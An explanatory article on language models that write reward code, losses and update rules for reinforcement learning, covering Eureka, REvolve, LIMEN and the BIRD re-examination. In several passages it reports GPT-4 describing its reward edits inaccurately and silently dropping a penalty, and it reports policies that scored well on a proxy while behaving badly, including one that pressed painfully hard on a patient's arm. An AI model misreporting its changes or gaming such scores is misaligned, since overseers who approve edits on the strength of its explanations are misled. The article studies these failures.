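# Language models as designers of reward functions and training objectives

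## Rewards, losses and update rules, and the search around them

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher later. People have usually written the reward function that computes this score by hand, along with the loss functions and learning algorithms that turn scores into adjustments. Since 2023, several research groups have had large language models write them instead. The language model proposes code, another system trains with it, and a separate score of the trained system determines whether the code is kept.

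Designing rewards by hand is slow and often gives disappointing results. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal. A language model can try many more versions than a person can, and it produces a program that people can read. Every such program is worth examining for its legibility and the selection pressure on it. Legibility is how far a reader can tell what the program rewards and predict how it will behave. Selection pressure is how far the separate score has moved the program away from what the language model would have written without that score.

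### A robot hand turning a cube

In one simulated task, a robot hand must turn a cube until it matches a target orientation. At every time step, the simulator supplies a state, which describes the joint angles, the cube's position and rotation, and the target. The hand's controller returns an action, which is a set of commands to the joints. In Ma and colleagues' version of the task, the state has 211 numbers and the action has 20. The function from states to actions is called the policy. In practice it is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters, called weights.

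The reward is a single number for each step. The return is the sum of rewards over a whole attempt, usually with a discount factor γ just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return.

A reward function can be a few lines of Python. Ma and colleagues print one for a hand rotating an object. It adds 0.5 times a rotation term to 0.3 times a closeness term and subtracts 0.2 times a speed penalty. The rotation term equals 1 when the object matches the target and drops exponentially as the mismatch grows. The closeness term does the same with the distance from the nearest fingertip to the object. The speed penalty switches on when the object's angular speed passes 0.5, is largest at that point, and shrinks towards zero as the object spins faster, so the code penalizes moderate spinning more than very fast spinning. This can be checked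 from the formula, but a reader who relied on the variable name would get it wrong.

A reward changes no weights by itself. For that the learning algorithm needs a loss, a quantity that depends on the parameters and that training pushes down. The standard textbook case is the loss of DQN (deep Q-network):

L = (Q(s, a) − (r + γ · max Q′(s′, a′)))²

Here Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Q′ is an older copy of the network, which stays fixed for a while to keep training stable. The loss is small when the estimate for this step is close to the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The gap between the two is called the temporal-difference error, and using one estimate as the target for another is called bootstrapping.

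The update rule is the full procedure that turns experience into changes in the parameters. The simplest version computes the gradient of the loss and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Update rules used in practice have more parts, such as extra networks, running averages and a store of past experience.

The usual baselines are DQN, PPO and SAC. DQN learns the estimates Q and picks the action with the highest one, which works when there are only a few actions. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly, using fresh experience and limiting how far each update can move it. SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a policy and value estimates together from stored experience, with a bonus for keeping the actions varied. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) class DQN as value-based and PPO and SAC as actor-critic methods, where the actor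 is the policy and the critic is the network that estimates returns. DQN would not suit the robot hand, which needs continuous joint commands; Ma and colleagues train theirs with PPO.

### The reward design problem

Ma and colleagues score a policy for turning a cube to a target orientation by its number of consecutive successes, where a success means a rotation error below 0.1. This score clearly measures whether the cube reaches the target, but it works poorly as a training reward. An untrained hand almost never succeeds, so nearly every attempt scores zero and training has almost no differences in score to learn from.

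The formal version of this predicament is the reward design problem, which Ma and colleagues trace to Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, a paper that starts from the complaint that reinforcement learning leaves the source of rewards unspecified. The problem has four ingredients:

- a world model M, consisting of the states, the actions and the rule for how one state leads to the next;
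- a space of reward functions to choose from;
- a learning algorithm A, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy trained on it in M;
- a fitness function F, which gives any policy a score. The designer can query F, by submitting a policy and getting a number back, and has no other access to it.

The task is to find the reward R that maximizes F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy produced by training with R and F scores that policy. The designer therefore judges a reward only by the resulting policy, not by how sensible the reward looks.

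The same structure applies to losses and whole algorithms, so the same terms can describe all of them. The inner objective is the reward, loss or update rule that the learner trains with. The outer score is F. The inner loop trains one learner with one objective, and the outer loop searches over objectives. A candidate is a proposal that goes through training.

### Why the best reward can differ from the goal

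The obvious shortcut is to use F itself as the learner's reward. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested this in a foraging world, a grid of nine squares with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The agent can detect the worm only when it is on the same square. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

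An agent rewarded 1 for eating and 0 for everything else ate 1.09 worms on average, while one that wandered at random ate 60.5. The eating-only agent failed because it planned with an inaccurate model of the world, in which food stayed where it had last appeared, and its reward gave it no incentive to look elsewhere. With the best reward that the search found, the average was 408.7. Although the designer cared only about worms eaten, that reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on a bonus for doing things the agent had not done recently.

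Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) set out a general explanation for this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, which is that a separate reward helps because the learner is limited. They used a similar worm world, but with the worm visible, and varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. At a depth of zero, the agent acted randomly whatever its reward. At a depth of eight, it could always plan a path to the worm, and no other reward could improve on the plain one. At depths in between, the best substitute reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. They conjecture that the advantage disappears for an agent without limits.

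These experiments use toy worlds with two adjustable weights, so they show only that the gap can be large. They still matter for the later work, because a reward that compensates for one learner's weaknesses may not suit another learner or preserve the designer's goal. Some added rewards, known as shaping rewards, provably leave the best policy unchanged and only speed up learning. A free search over reward code doesn't guarantee this, and in the worm world a shaping reward would not have been enough.

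The outer score F, here the count of successes, never enters the learner's gradient. PPO updates the hand's policy to increase return under R, and F is used only after training, to rank the finished policies. If R rewards something useless, the learner will pursue it. Singh and colleagues found a mild case in another grid world, where the agent had to open boxes to get food. Some rewards kept the boxes open more often than the best reward did, and the agent then spent less time eating. The search ranked those rewards lower because their agents ate less, but it would have ranked them higher if the outer score had counted open boxes.

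Everything therefore depends on the fitness measure F. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) object in *REvolve* that this is circular, because anyone who can write a good fitness measure could arguably write a good reward just as easily. The objection seems wrong for the cube and the worm, where success is easy to check but hard to learn from. It does apply to tasks such as driving, where nobody has a formula for doing it well, and there Hazra and colleagues use scores from human judges instead.

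### The search loop

Most of the systems built since 2023 run some version of the same cycle.

1. Researchers write a prompt that describes the task and the code that the objective must fit into. Often the prompt also contains existing objectives. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, start theirs with several established losses and the scores those losses achieved. Where the search begins from a working program, that program is the seed program.
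2. The language model writes one or more candidates.
3. Automatic tests weed out broken code, for instance functions whose output has the wrong shape. In the system of Lu and colleagues a failure goes back to the model with the error message, and it tries again.
4. A learner trains with the candidate, while everything outside the search stays the same.
5. An evaluation of the trained learner produces the outer score.
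6. The score goes back into the prompt. Some systems add detail: Ma and colleagues include a record of how each component of the reward moved during training, because a lone score gives no clue about which component failed.
7. The model writes the next candidates, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

The language model uses the outer score, F, when it writes the code for the inner objective. The learner is trained only on that objective, so F affects it through the code.

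The outer score in step 5 can be defined in several ways, and the definition affects which candidates score well. Li and colleagues use the return of the policy produced by a full training run, averaged over several random seeds. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, use the best return at any checkpoint during training, which does not penalise an algorithm whose performance peaks and then collapses. Averaging the return over the whole of training would favour algorithms that learn quickly.

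The score is also noisy. On one robot task, picking up an object and placing it, Li and colleagues trained the same evolved program with three random seeds and got returns of 2.9, 2887.3 and 3.9. A search that tried each candidate once could easily keep a poor one that got a lucky seed or discard a good one. Repeating runs reduces this risk, but one full evaluation in their set-up takes 4 to 10 hours of GPU time. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the chosen candidate is, so results on held-out tasks, which played no part in the choice, deserve more trust than scores from the search itself.

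### Mutation, crossover and islands

Systems differ more in how they generate new candidates from earlier ones. The simplest policy is greedy search, which keeps only the best candidate so far and prompts the model for improved versions of it. Hazra and colleagues argue that Eureka works this way and so is not strictly an evolutionary algorithm, although Ma and colleagues describe it as one. Hazra and colleagues worry that greedy search converges prematurely, because it can discard a candidate that has a mediocre total score but contains one very good component.

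Evolutionary search instead keeps a population of candidates and creates new ones through mutation and crossover, operations borrowed from genetics. Mutation changes one parent. In REvolve, the language model receives a reward function and an instruction to modify one component, such as the term for smooth driving. For crossover, the model receives two parents and an instruction to combine their best components. Higher-scoring candidates are more likely to become parents, but weaker ones can still be chosen.

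Hazra and colleagues also split the population into islands, sub-populations that evolve separately. A new reward function joins its island only if it scores at least the island's average. They chose the average over the maximum to keep variety. The separation stops one early success from taking over the whole population, while occasional migration of candidates between islands lets good ideas spread.

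In older evolutionary methods, mutation and crossover were random edits, and most random edits to a program break it. A language model can read both parent programs and write a child that runs. The child reflects both the parents and what the model learned about good code from its training data.

### What the search can change

Researchers have aimed this loop at three targets, which differ in how much of training they control.

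| Search target | What the candidate code determines | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code | The number the learner receives at each step | The loss, the update rule and the networks | Ma and colleagues; Hazra and colleagues |
| Loss function | The quantity whose gradient moves the parameters | The training data, the model and the training settings | Lu and colleagues |
| Full update rule | The loss, plus any extra networks and internal state it needs | The policy network, the optimiser and the surrounding training loop | Sygkounas and colleagues |

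The DQN formula contains the reward as the single symbol r, so a search over rewards can change only how r is produced. A search over losses can rewrite the whole formula. A search over update rules can also add components around it, such as the older copy Q′ or an unrequested second network. Li and colleagues' search is nearly this broad. They let the model rewrite five components of working SAC, PPO and DQN programs, including the targets, the losses and the processing of rewards.

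Rewards, losses and update rules also differ in how widely they can be used. A reward function belongs to one task, so code that rewards turning a cube is no use for training a robot to walk. Lu and colleagues stress that a loss can serve across many tasks. The same is true of an update rule. But losses and update rules are also fragile. Sygkounas and colleagues point out that the parts of a training procedure depend on each other so closely that a small change to one can break the rest.

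Writing an update rule gives a language model more control over the training machinery than writing a reward function does, but not necessarily more control over the resulting behaviour. A reward function can redefine the task in one line. An agent trained with an unusual update rule on a standard benchmark still learns from the benchmark's reward, which also determines the outer score. If the worry is a system that pursues the wrong thing, the reward function needs the closest watching, even though it is the narrowest design target.

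### The search before language models

People ran this kind of search before language models could write usable code. Ma and colleagues mention several evolutionary searches for rewards from 2010 onwards, all of which only tuned parameters inside templates that people had supplied. Other researchers used neural objectives, which are stored in the weights of a neural network rather than written as code.

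In the closest earlier work, *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched over loss functions for DQN-style learners. They represented each loss as a graph of at most 20 nodes, with nodes such as an addition, a maximum or the application of a network. The inner loop trained an agent with the loss. The outer loop scored the loss by the agent's average return across all training episodes, scaled for each environment, so the score reflected how quickly the agent learned as well as how well it performed at the end.

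The population held 300 programs, each defining a loss. In each round the search drew 25 at random, took the best as the parent, replaced one of its nodes with a random operation, and removed the oldest member of the population. Several quick checks saved computing time. Each program had to output a single number and depend on the policy's parameters. If it gave the same outputs as an earlier program on ten random inputs, it inherited the earlier score without any training. Other programs had to perform well enough on CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, before moving on to harder environments. With 300 processors the search went through about 20,000 programs in three days.

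The search run by Co-Reyes and colleagues rediscovered temporal-difference learning when it started from random graphs. When it started from DQN instead, it converged faster and scored higher. It also produced two new losses, DQNClipped and DQNReg, that did well on Atari games even though the search had used only simple control tasks and grid worlds. The formulas were readable, and the researchers noticed that they resembled recent human-designed fixes for DQN's tendency to overestimate returns.

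Three years later, Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 losses. The two counts are not directly comparable, because each of Lu's evaluations required fine-tuning a language model with seven billion parameters, and 20,000 such runs would have been infeasible. A search that small can work only if a large share of the proposals are reasonable to begin with. Co-Reyes and colleagues relied on random edits and extensive selection. When a language model proposes the losses, much of their quality may be present before selection starts.

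## Eureka: reward code scored by task success

Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) searches for reward code for simulated robots. GPT-4 writes the code, PPO trains a policy with each candidate, and the outer score F is the benchmark's own measure of success. Eureka lets us separate what a language model achieves on its first attempt from what the search adds. Later systems for the same job routinely use it as a baseline.

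### Source code in, reward code out

GPT-4's prompt contains a task description and part of the simulator's source code. A script trims the code to the part that computes the robot's observations and leaves out any existing reward. The remaining code provides the names of the quantities the reward may use. The rest of the prompt is general advice, such as returning each reward component under its own name and using exponentials to keep components within a fixed range.

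GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently from this prompt. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. Eureka trains one policy with each working candidate. It then puts the candidate with the highest F back into the prompt, and GPT-4 writes 16 revisions of it. A run has five iterations, which makes 80 candidates. Ma and colleagues made five independent runs for every task, so each final reward is the best of up to 400 candidates.

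Eureka adds the winning candidate to the next prompt, along with a report called reward reflection. The report lists F and the value of every reward component at regular checkpoints during training, with the maximum, mean and minimum of each. The prompt also includes rules of thumb for revising the reward. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. If a component hardly changes during training, the learner can't improve it, so GPT-4 should rescale it, rewrite it or drop it. If a component is much larger than the rest, GPT-4 should rescale it.

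In one run with a simulated humanoid, the reward component for forward speed climbed from 1 to 204, while the component for upright posture stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 flattened the exponential in each component, which brought the two much closer in size, and added a penalty for effort. The task score F rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Each score comes from a single training run, so some of the gain may be luck.

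### A reward for turning an object

Three kinds of edit to a simpler draft produced the reward for turning an object, which has rotation, closeness and speed terms. In the table, d is the rotation mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1, x is the distance from the nearest fingertip to the object, and ω is the object's angular speed.

| Kind of edit | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Change a constant | Rotation term exp(−20·d) | exp(−30·d) |
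| Change a formula | Distance term x | exp(−10·x), kept between 0 and 1 |
| Add a component | No speed term | Penalty exp(−5·(ω − 0.5)) when ω is above 0.5 |

The new constant makes the rotation term stricter, reducing its value at a mismatch of 0.1 from 0.14 to 0.05. The new formula fixes a mistake in the draft, which added the raw distance to the reward and so rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object. The new component's penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, which is the flaw noted earlier. GPT-4 made the same mistake in another run on this task, where it explained the term as a penalty for large angular velocities, but F still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 in that run.

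The rotation term has a less visible problem. The simulator describes an orientation with four numbers, and flipping all their signs gives the same orientation. The term gives full reward for one version and almost none for the other, so a perfectly placed object can earn almost no rotation reward. F measures only how the trained hand behaves, so a candidate can win with terms that don't do what their names suggest, and nothing in the search pushes GPT-4 to correct them.

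### The comparison with expert rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks in the IsaacGym simulator, using 10 robot bodies, including four-legged robots, a quadcopter and several hands. Nine tasks came with the simulator, and the other 20 came from Dexterity, a benchmark in which two hands do things like pour from a kettle or throw an object from one palm to the other. They compared Eureka's rewards with those that each benchmark's designers had written for the same tasks.

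The evaluation trained five policies with PPO on each final reward, took each policy's best score across 10 checkpoints, and averaged the five scores. The PPO settings were the ones that worked well with the human rewards, which puts Eureka at a disadvantage. However, Eureka chose its reward from hundreds of candidates using the same F that was then used to measure the result. The five new training runs correct for a candidate that scored well by luck, but the evaluation had no held-out task.

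The headline claim is that Eureka's rewards beat the experts' on 83% of tasks. According to the detailed results, Eureka exceeded or performed on par with the human reward on 24 of the 29 tasks (all nine from IsaacGym and 15 of the 20 from Dexterity). That is 83%, so the headline figure appears to include ties.

The average normalised improvement of 52% is measured on a scale where 0 is the score of a policy trained directly on F and 1 is the score of a policy trained on the human reward. Because a few tasks had extreme values, the researchers limited every task's score to the range from 0 to 3 before averaging. One of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet drawer scored 11.98, which would count as 3. The upper limit keeps a few very high scores from dominating the average, but the lower limit hides how much worse some rewards may have done than training directly on F.

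Two more tests suggest that the result doesn't depend on a single model or simulator. With the weaker GPT-3.5, scores dropped but still matched or exceeded the human level on most of the IsaacGym tasks. In MuJoCo, another simulator, a humanoid trained with Eureka's reward reached a speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official reward.

Eureka's showpiece was pen spinning, in which a simulated five-finger hand had to turn a pen through a fixed sequence of poses as many times as possible. The researchers first trained a policy to turn the pen to random poses, using a reward that Eureka wrote. They then trained it further on the fixed sequence with the same reward, after which the hand spun the pen for many cycles in a row. A policy that skipped either stage couldn't complete a single cycle. The result therefore depended on the researchers' division of the task into two stages as well as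 on Eureka's reward.

### L2R, the template approach

The main automated competitor was L2R, which Yu, Gileadi and colleagues had introduced a few months earlier in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023). In L2R, a language model first fills in a template that describes the desired motion. Given a second prompt, it turns the description into calls to reward functions that people have already written. It chooses the functions and their settings but can't invent a new formula.

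Ma and colleagues show the reward that their version of L2R produced for the running humanoid, three lines that set a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and an angle to the target of 0. The reward is easy to read, but it scored 0.0 on the normalised scale. The task was to run as fast as possible, and L2R's template cannot reward that because it penalises any departure from a set speed. L2R performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on two-handed tasks, even when the comparison used only Eureka's first iteration so that both methods had tried the same number of rewards.

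The researchers built L2R's ready-made functions from pieces of the human rewards, which helped it in the comparison. But the experiment differed from the setting L2R was designed for, which was many tasks with one robot, a controller that plans actions on the fly, and a person typing corrections. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that free-form code beats a fixed menu of terms when PPO is used for training. Free-form code is also somewhat less legible, since a page of exponentials is harder to check than three settings.

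### What iteration and reflection add

To test the evolutionary search, Ma and colleagues compared two iterations of 16 candidates with a single batch of 32 first attempts. The single batch did worse on both benchmarks, so they concluded that the evolutionary search was indispensable. To test reward reflection, they reduced the feedback to the values of F alone. This lowered the average normalised score on the IsaacGym tasks by 28.6%, with larger losses for robots that have more joints and sensors.

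The most thorough re-examination so far is *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic, its Fellows Program and the University of Edinburgh. They rebuilt Eureka and other methods in a common benchmark called BIRD and had Claude Opus 5 write every reward. In one experiment, they had Eureka generate 80 candidate rewards for each of ten robot-arm tasks and varied only how many it generated per iteration. Five rounds of 16, the schedule Ma and colleagues used, did no better than a single round of 80 with no feedback. The single round's success rate was 0.01 higher across all ten tasks and 0.04 higher on the three hardest, but the intervals for both differences include zero.

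With only 16 candidates in total, feedback did help on three of the ten tasks, and a single round performed worst on those three. So feedback seems to matter when the task is hard and candidates are few. With a large batch, the first attempts usually already include a good reward. F is still needed to pick one program out of 80, but sending its score back to the language model is no longer useful.

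The BIRD researchers also switched 30 design choices on and off in Eureka and two other methods, across nine tasks. Feedback on individual reward components, which is the core of reward reflection, showed no clear benefit. Neither did the environment's source code. Only four choices clearly helped:

- a summary of the feedback in place of the full record;
- a memory of the last four turns;
- task success as the outer score;
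- keeping the checkpoint at which the policy earned most under its own reward.

This doesn't refute the 28.6% result, because the tasks and the language model were different. A stronger model may need less diagnosis to write a decent reward, but the researchers didn't vary the model, so they can't tell whether that explains the difference. Still, the original claim that these parts are what make Eureka work in general now looks too strong.

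In an earlier re-run, reported in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025), Eureka's performance got worse during the search on 23% of IsaacGym tasks, and the language model sometimes cycled among the same few constants. Both can easily happen because of how the loop is designed. Each iteration starts from the best candidate of the previous iteration, even if an older one was better. The prompt keeps only that candidate and its report, so GPT-4 has no record of the values it has already tried. The benefit of a four-turn memory in BIRD fits this explanation. Eureka does return the best reward from the whole run, so these problems mostly waste training.

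Several successors try to use the search history better. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) give a language model agent files containing all past candidates, training curves and error messages, and let it choose what to read before it writes the next batch. With the same number of trained policies, its success rate on ten Dexterity tasks was 29.9% above the average of five competing methods, so the figure is not a margin over Eureka alone. *R²E* (2026) criticises Eureka for drawing all its samples from the same prompt, and instead assigns different roles to parallel calls of the model.

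Claims to have beaten Eureka are hard to judge without knowing the search budget. The Eureka-style baseline in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses the much newer GPT-6 Astra, but it runs only two rounds of two candidates, compared with 80 candidates per run in the original. *MLREF* (2026) keeps Eureka's environment settings, but runs its own search three times on each task and uses the reward from the best run. The main BIRD comparison used eight candidates per iteration, half of Eureka's usual number. REvolve did best there on three of the four task groups, and the results of the other methods, including Eureka, were hard to distinguish.

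### How new the rewards are

Ma and colleagues also tested whether Eureka was just rewriting human rewards in cleaner code. On the IsaacGym tasks, they computed both Eureka's reward and the human one at every step of a training run and measured the correlation. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones and still outperformed them, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. A few correlations were negative, including −0.26 for a cube-turning reward with a normalised score of 1.45 and −0.30 for the drawer reward that scored 11.98. The researchers took this as a sign that Eureka can find principles of reward design that go against human intuition.

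The drawer reward is the sum of three terms. Two of them reward the gripper for approaching the handle, and neither can exceed 1. The third is exp(20·y), where y is how far the drawer is open. F counts a success when y passes 0.39, and at that point the third term is worth about 2,400. In effect the reward is a smoothed version of F with a small bonus for reaching the handle, which is easy to understand even if it is very different from what the benchmark's designers wrote.

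BIRD tests novelty differently, using a distance between rewards that ignores shaping, meaning added terms that leave the best policy unchanged. A distance of 0 means that two rewards favour the same policies. Eureka's rewards for the robot-arm tasks were about 0.2 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Further iterations did not bring Eureka's rewards closer, and closeness did not predict the score. Two rewards can thus correlate poorly step by step and still encourage much the same behaviour. This may explain some of the novelty that Ma and colleagues found, but nobody has applied the newer measure to their original rewards.

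### Human rewards and human comments

Eureka can also start from a human-written reward, which replaces the first iteration. On the tasks that Ma and colleagues selected, starting this way did better than either the human reward or Eureka alone. For the kettle task, one round of revision raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91. Their explanation is that people know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

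On a task of throwing an object from one hand to the other, the success rate rose from 0.33 to 0.64 after GPT-4 edited the reward code. According to GPT-4's explanation, the edit would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance part unchanged, but it actually lowered the coefficient on rotation from 0.2 to 0.1 and raised the coefficient on distance from 10 to 12.5. Someone who relied on the explanation to approve the edit would have misunderstood what it changed.

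In the human-feedback variant, a person's comments replace both F and reward reflection, and GPT-4 writes one reward per iteration. The researchers used it to teach a humanoid to run. The first policy moved in forward squat jumps, so the person asked for running. The second waddled with its torso close to the ground, and the third hopped on one foot. In the fourth reward, GPT-4 silently dropped the penalty for a low torso that it had added earlier. Because the reward was readable code, the person could see the omission and asked for the penalty back.

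Twenty students then compared videos of the resulting runner with videos of the best runner Eureka had produced using F. A large majority preferred the one trained with human comments, although it was slower.

The final reward also shows how readable code can mislead. One line is commented as a penalty for jumping with both feet off the ground, but it checks whether entries 54 and 55 of the observation list are zero. According to the researchers' published observation code for this robot, those entries are forces on two joints, and the force-sensor readings begin at entry 75. The comment is easy to understand, but finding the error requires counting through 108 numbers. Neither the person's feedback nor the students' votes would have revealed it, because both were about how the robot moved.

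### The dependence on a human-written score

Except in its human-feedback variant, Eureka needs someone to supply F. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) objects that the search implicitly relies on performance metrics that people defined in advance. Ma and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation. They say that F must exist and be easy to define, and that a goal such as running with a stable gait has no obvious formula.

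F can even override the instructions. The printed descriptions of two door tasks both give the goal as closing an open door, but F counts a success in one when the distance between the door handles is above 0.5, and in the other when it is below 0.5. At least one description must be wrong, and apart from the task's name, GPT-4 has only the scores from which to work out which way the door should move. Selection pressure corrects the faulty instruction in this case, but it would work just as well in favour of a faulty F.

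The running humanoid is an example of that, because the gait most students disliked scored higher on F, which measured forward progress. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of policies from several reward-search methods on a benchmark of humanoid tasks. Nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. On a task of scratching a patient's itch, one policy scored well while pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Ratings from two people involved in the research are weak evidence about taste, but the force was measured and does not depend on their judgment.

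The same researchers also built ERA-U, a variant that replaces F, the benchmark's score, in the search with ratings from a model that interprets frames from videos of each policy. ERA-U ranked above Eureka overall. The researchers did use task success on four tasks to choose among versions of the method, but the ranking held when they left those tasks out. The model's ratings differed most from the benchmark's scores on the best policies, where the search most depends on telling good from very good.

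## REvolve and LIMEN: other ways to judge and build reward code

Before a Eureka search can start, someone must write a formula that measures success and decide which numbers the policy will receive about its surroundings. REvolve replaces the formula with people's judgments of the trained policies. LIMEN keeps the formula, but its language model writes the code for the policy's observations as well as the reward.

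### People as the outer score

Hazra and colleagues built REvolve for behaviour that people recognise as good but find hard to define. They tested it on simulated driving, humanoid locomotion and object handling with a robot hand. People compare videos of two trained policies and pick the better one. REvolve converts these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, to give its search a score for every candidate.

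If candidates A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the standard Elo formula gives the expected chance that A wins:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After the comparison, A's rating changes by K · (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With the step size K at 32, a common choice in chess, a candidate gains 16 points for beating a rival with the same rating and 24 for beating one rated 200 points higher.

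Raters just have to agree on which of two policies is better, not on what a seven out of ten looks like. But the rating is only relative, so if every car in a batch crashes, one still has the highest rating, whereas a success rate would be zero for all of them.

Human judgement is also scarce. Sixteen candidates make 120 possible pairs, and the 80 candidates of one Eureka run make 3,160. People can realistically judge only some of these, so each rating depends on only a few comparisons. A single comparison can put two equally good candidates 32 points apart. Raters may also disagree about what good driving is, and collecting more votes won't resolve that disagreement.

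REvolve also uses its raters' comments by adding them to later prompts. In the experiments, agents trained on REvolve's rewards outperformed those trained on rewards from other leading methods, including Eureka.

Researchers more often use such comparisons to train a neural network that predicts what people prefer, and then use its output as the reward. REvolve uses them only to decide which reward programs survive. The raters' preferences therefore end up in code that people can read, but only to the extent that the language model writes terms for them. If raters dislike a car that follows others too closely and no candidate program measures that distance, their votes can do little to correct the behavior.

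### Small edits and separate populations

Sygkounas and colleagues, who later extended REvolve from reward functions to update rules, call its small edits to reward code micro mutations. They argue that these suit short reward expressions because a local edit can change behaviour gradually. For example, halving a penalty for jerky steering might make the driver slightly jerkier rather than unable to drive. Small edits also help a reader see why a rating changed. When parent and child differ in one term, that term is the obvious explanation, although a lucky training run could produce the same change.

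Each of REvolve's islands starts with its own independently generated reward functions. A new reward function joins an island if its rating exceeds the island's average, and it replaces the lowest-rated member, so the population stays the same size. Suppose an island holds three reward functions rated 1400, 1500 and 1600, for an average of 1500. A new one rated 1520 would replace the one rated 1400, even though it is well below the best. The average would then be 1540, so a second new one rated 1520 would be rejected.

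This rule needs ratings that are comparable across the island, which is harder to guarantee with human judges than with a formula. A new candidate that happened to be compared with weak ones may enter with a rating that is too high.

Some methods judge reward code without human raters. The survey *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that reward-writing methods differ mainly in what triggers a revision and what feedback the language model gets. In Text2Reward, the model revises the code until it runs. In another method, the model itself ranks recordings of the trained policy and adjusts the reward to match its ranking. This removes the shortage of raters, but the same model writes the reward and judges the result, so it could easily miss the same problem in both steps.

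### Searching over observations as well

Reward search can fail because the policy's observations are inadequate, and no change to the reward will fix that. For example, a reward function may use an object's exact position while the policy receives a poor description of that position. The reward then scores the policy's actions accurately, but the policy lacks the information to choose them well.

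Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, therefore search over both parts together. Their system, LIMEN, evolves a pair of programs called an interface. The program φ turns the simulator's full state into a list of at most 512 numbers, which the policy receives. The program R computes the reward from the state, the action and the next state. The search looks for the pair whose trained policy has the highest expected F, which here is the success rate.

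Each search tries 30 interfaces, one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives a parent interface, some of the best and most varied earlier ones, and recent failures with their error messages. The prompt also includes advice to redesign the observations or the reward if the parent's success rate is 0%, and to simplify if it is above 90%. PPO then trains policies with the new interface from three random seeds, and their mean success rate is the outer score.

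LIMEN stores the results in a MAP-Elites archive, a grid that keeps the best candidate of each type. The axes are the number of observation entries and the complexity of the reward code, so a candidate with a short observation and a simple reward doesn't compete with one that has a long observation and an elaborate reward. About 70% of the time, LIMEN draws the parent from the whole archive, favouring high scores. Otherwise it picks at random from one of the archive's islands (subpopulations). Since 30 candidates typically fill 15 to 20 cells, there is little competition within most cells, and most of the selection pressure must come from the choice of parents and the examples in the prompt.

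### Results on five tasks

Three of the tasks take place in grid worlds. The easy one is to pick up a particular object, and the medium one is to place one object beside another. In the hard one, the agent must find a pyramid in a four-room world and pick it up, which turns it into a ball, then put the ball next to a hexagon. The other two tasks use simulated robots. A four-legged Go1 must survive repeated shoves of 150 to 400 newtons while staying, on average, within 10 centimetres of its starting point. A Panda arm must follow a moving target with an average error below 2 centimetres.

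Jaswal and colleagues compared the joint search with searches that changed only the observations or only the reward. They then retrained each winning interface with ten new seeds. The last column shows the result with the default observations and a reward given only for success.

| Task | Joint search | Observations only | Reward only | No search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy grid | 99% | 100% | At least 90% | 55% |
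| Medium grid | 99% | 99% | 19% | 9% |
| Hard grid | 85% | 33% | 1% | 7% |
| Go1 balance | 48% | 7% | 44% | 7% |
| Panda tracking | 45% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that only the joint search avoids a catastrophic failure on every task, and the table supports that. Their claim that it consistently performs better is wrong. Changing the observations alone was enough on the easy and medium grids. Changing the reward alone came within four points of the joint search on the Go1 and beat it by 25 points on the Panda arm. The joint search had a large advantage only on the hard grid.

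That advantage is also unreliable. When the researchers ran the joint search five times on the hard grid, two searches found interfaces with success rates of 76% and 69%. The other three stayed below 10%, so a single search would more likely have failed. The 85% in the table comes from retraining the best of the five. The practical reason to search over both parts is that users don't have to know beforehand which one is limiting the learner.

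In the grid worlds, the default observation is a flattened 7 × 7 view around the agent. It doesn't directly encode where objects are relative to each other, and a better reward can't add that information. On the robots, the default observations already contain what the policy needs, but a reward given only on success provides almost nothing to learn from. The reward-only search stands in for methods such as Eureka, but it uses LIMEN's search procedure and starts from default observations. We therefore can't infer from its failures on the grids how Eureka does on benchmarks whose designers had already chosen useful observations.

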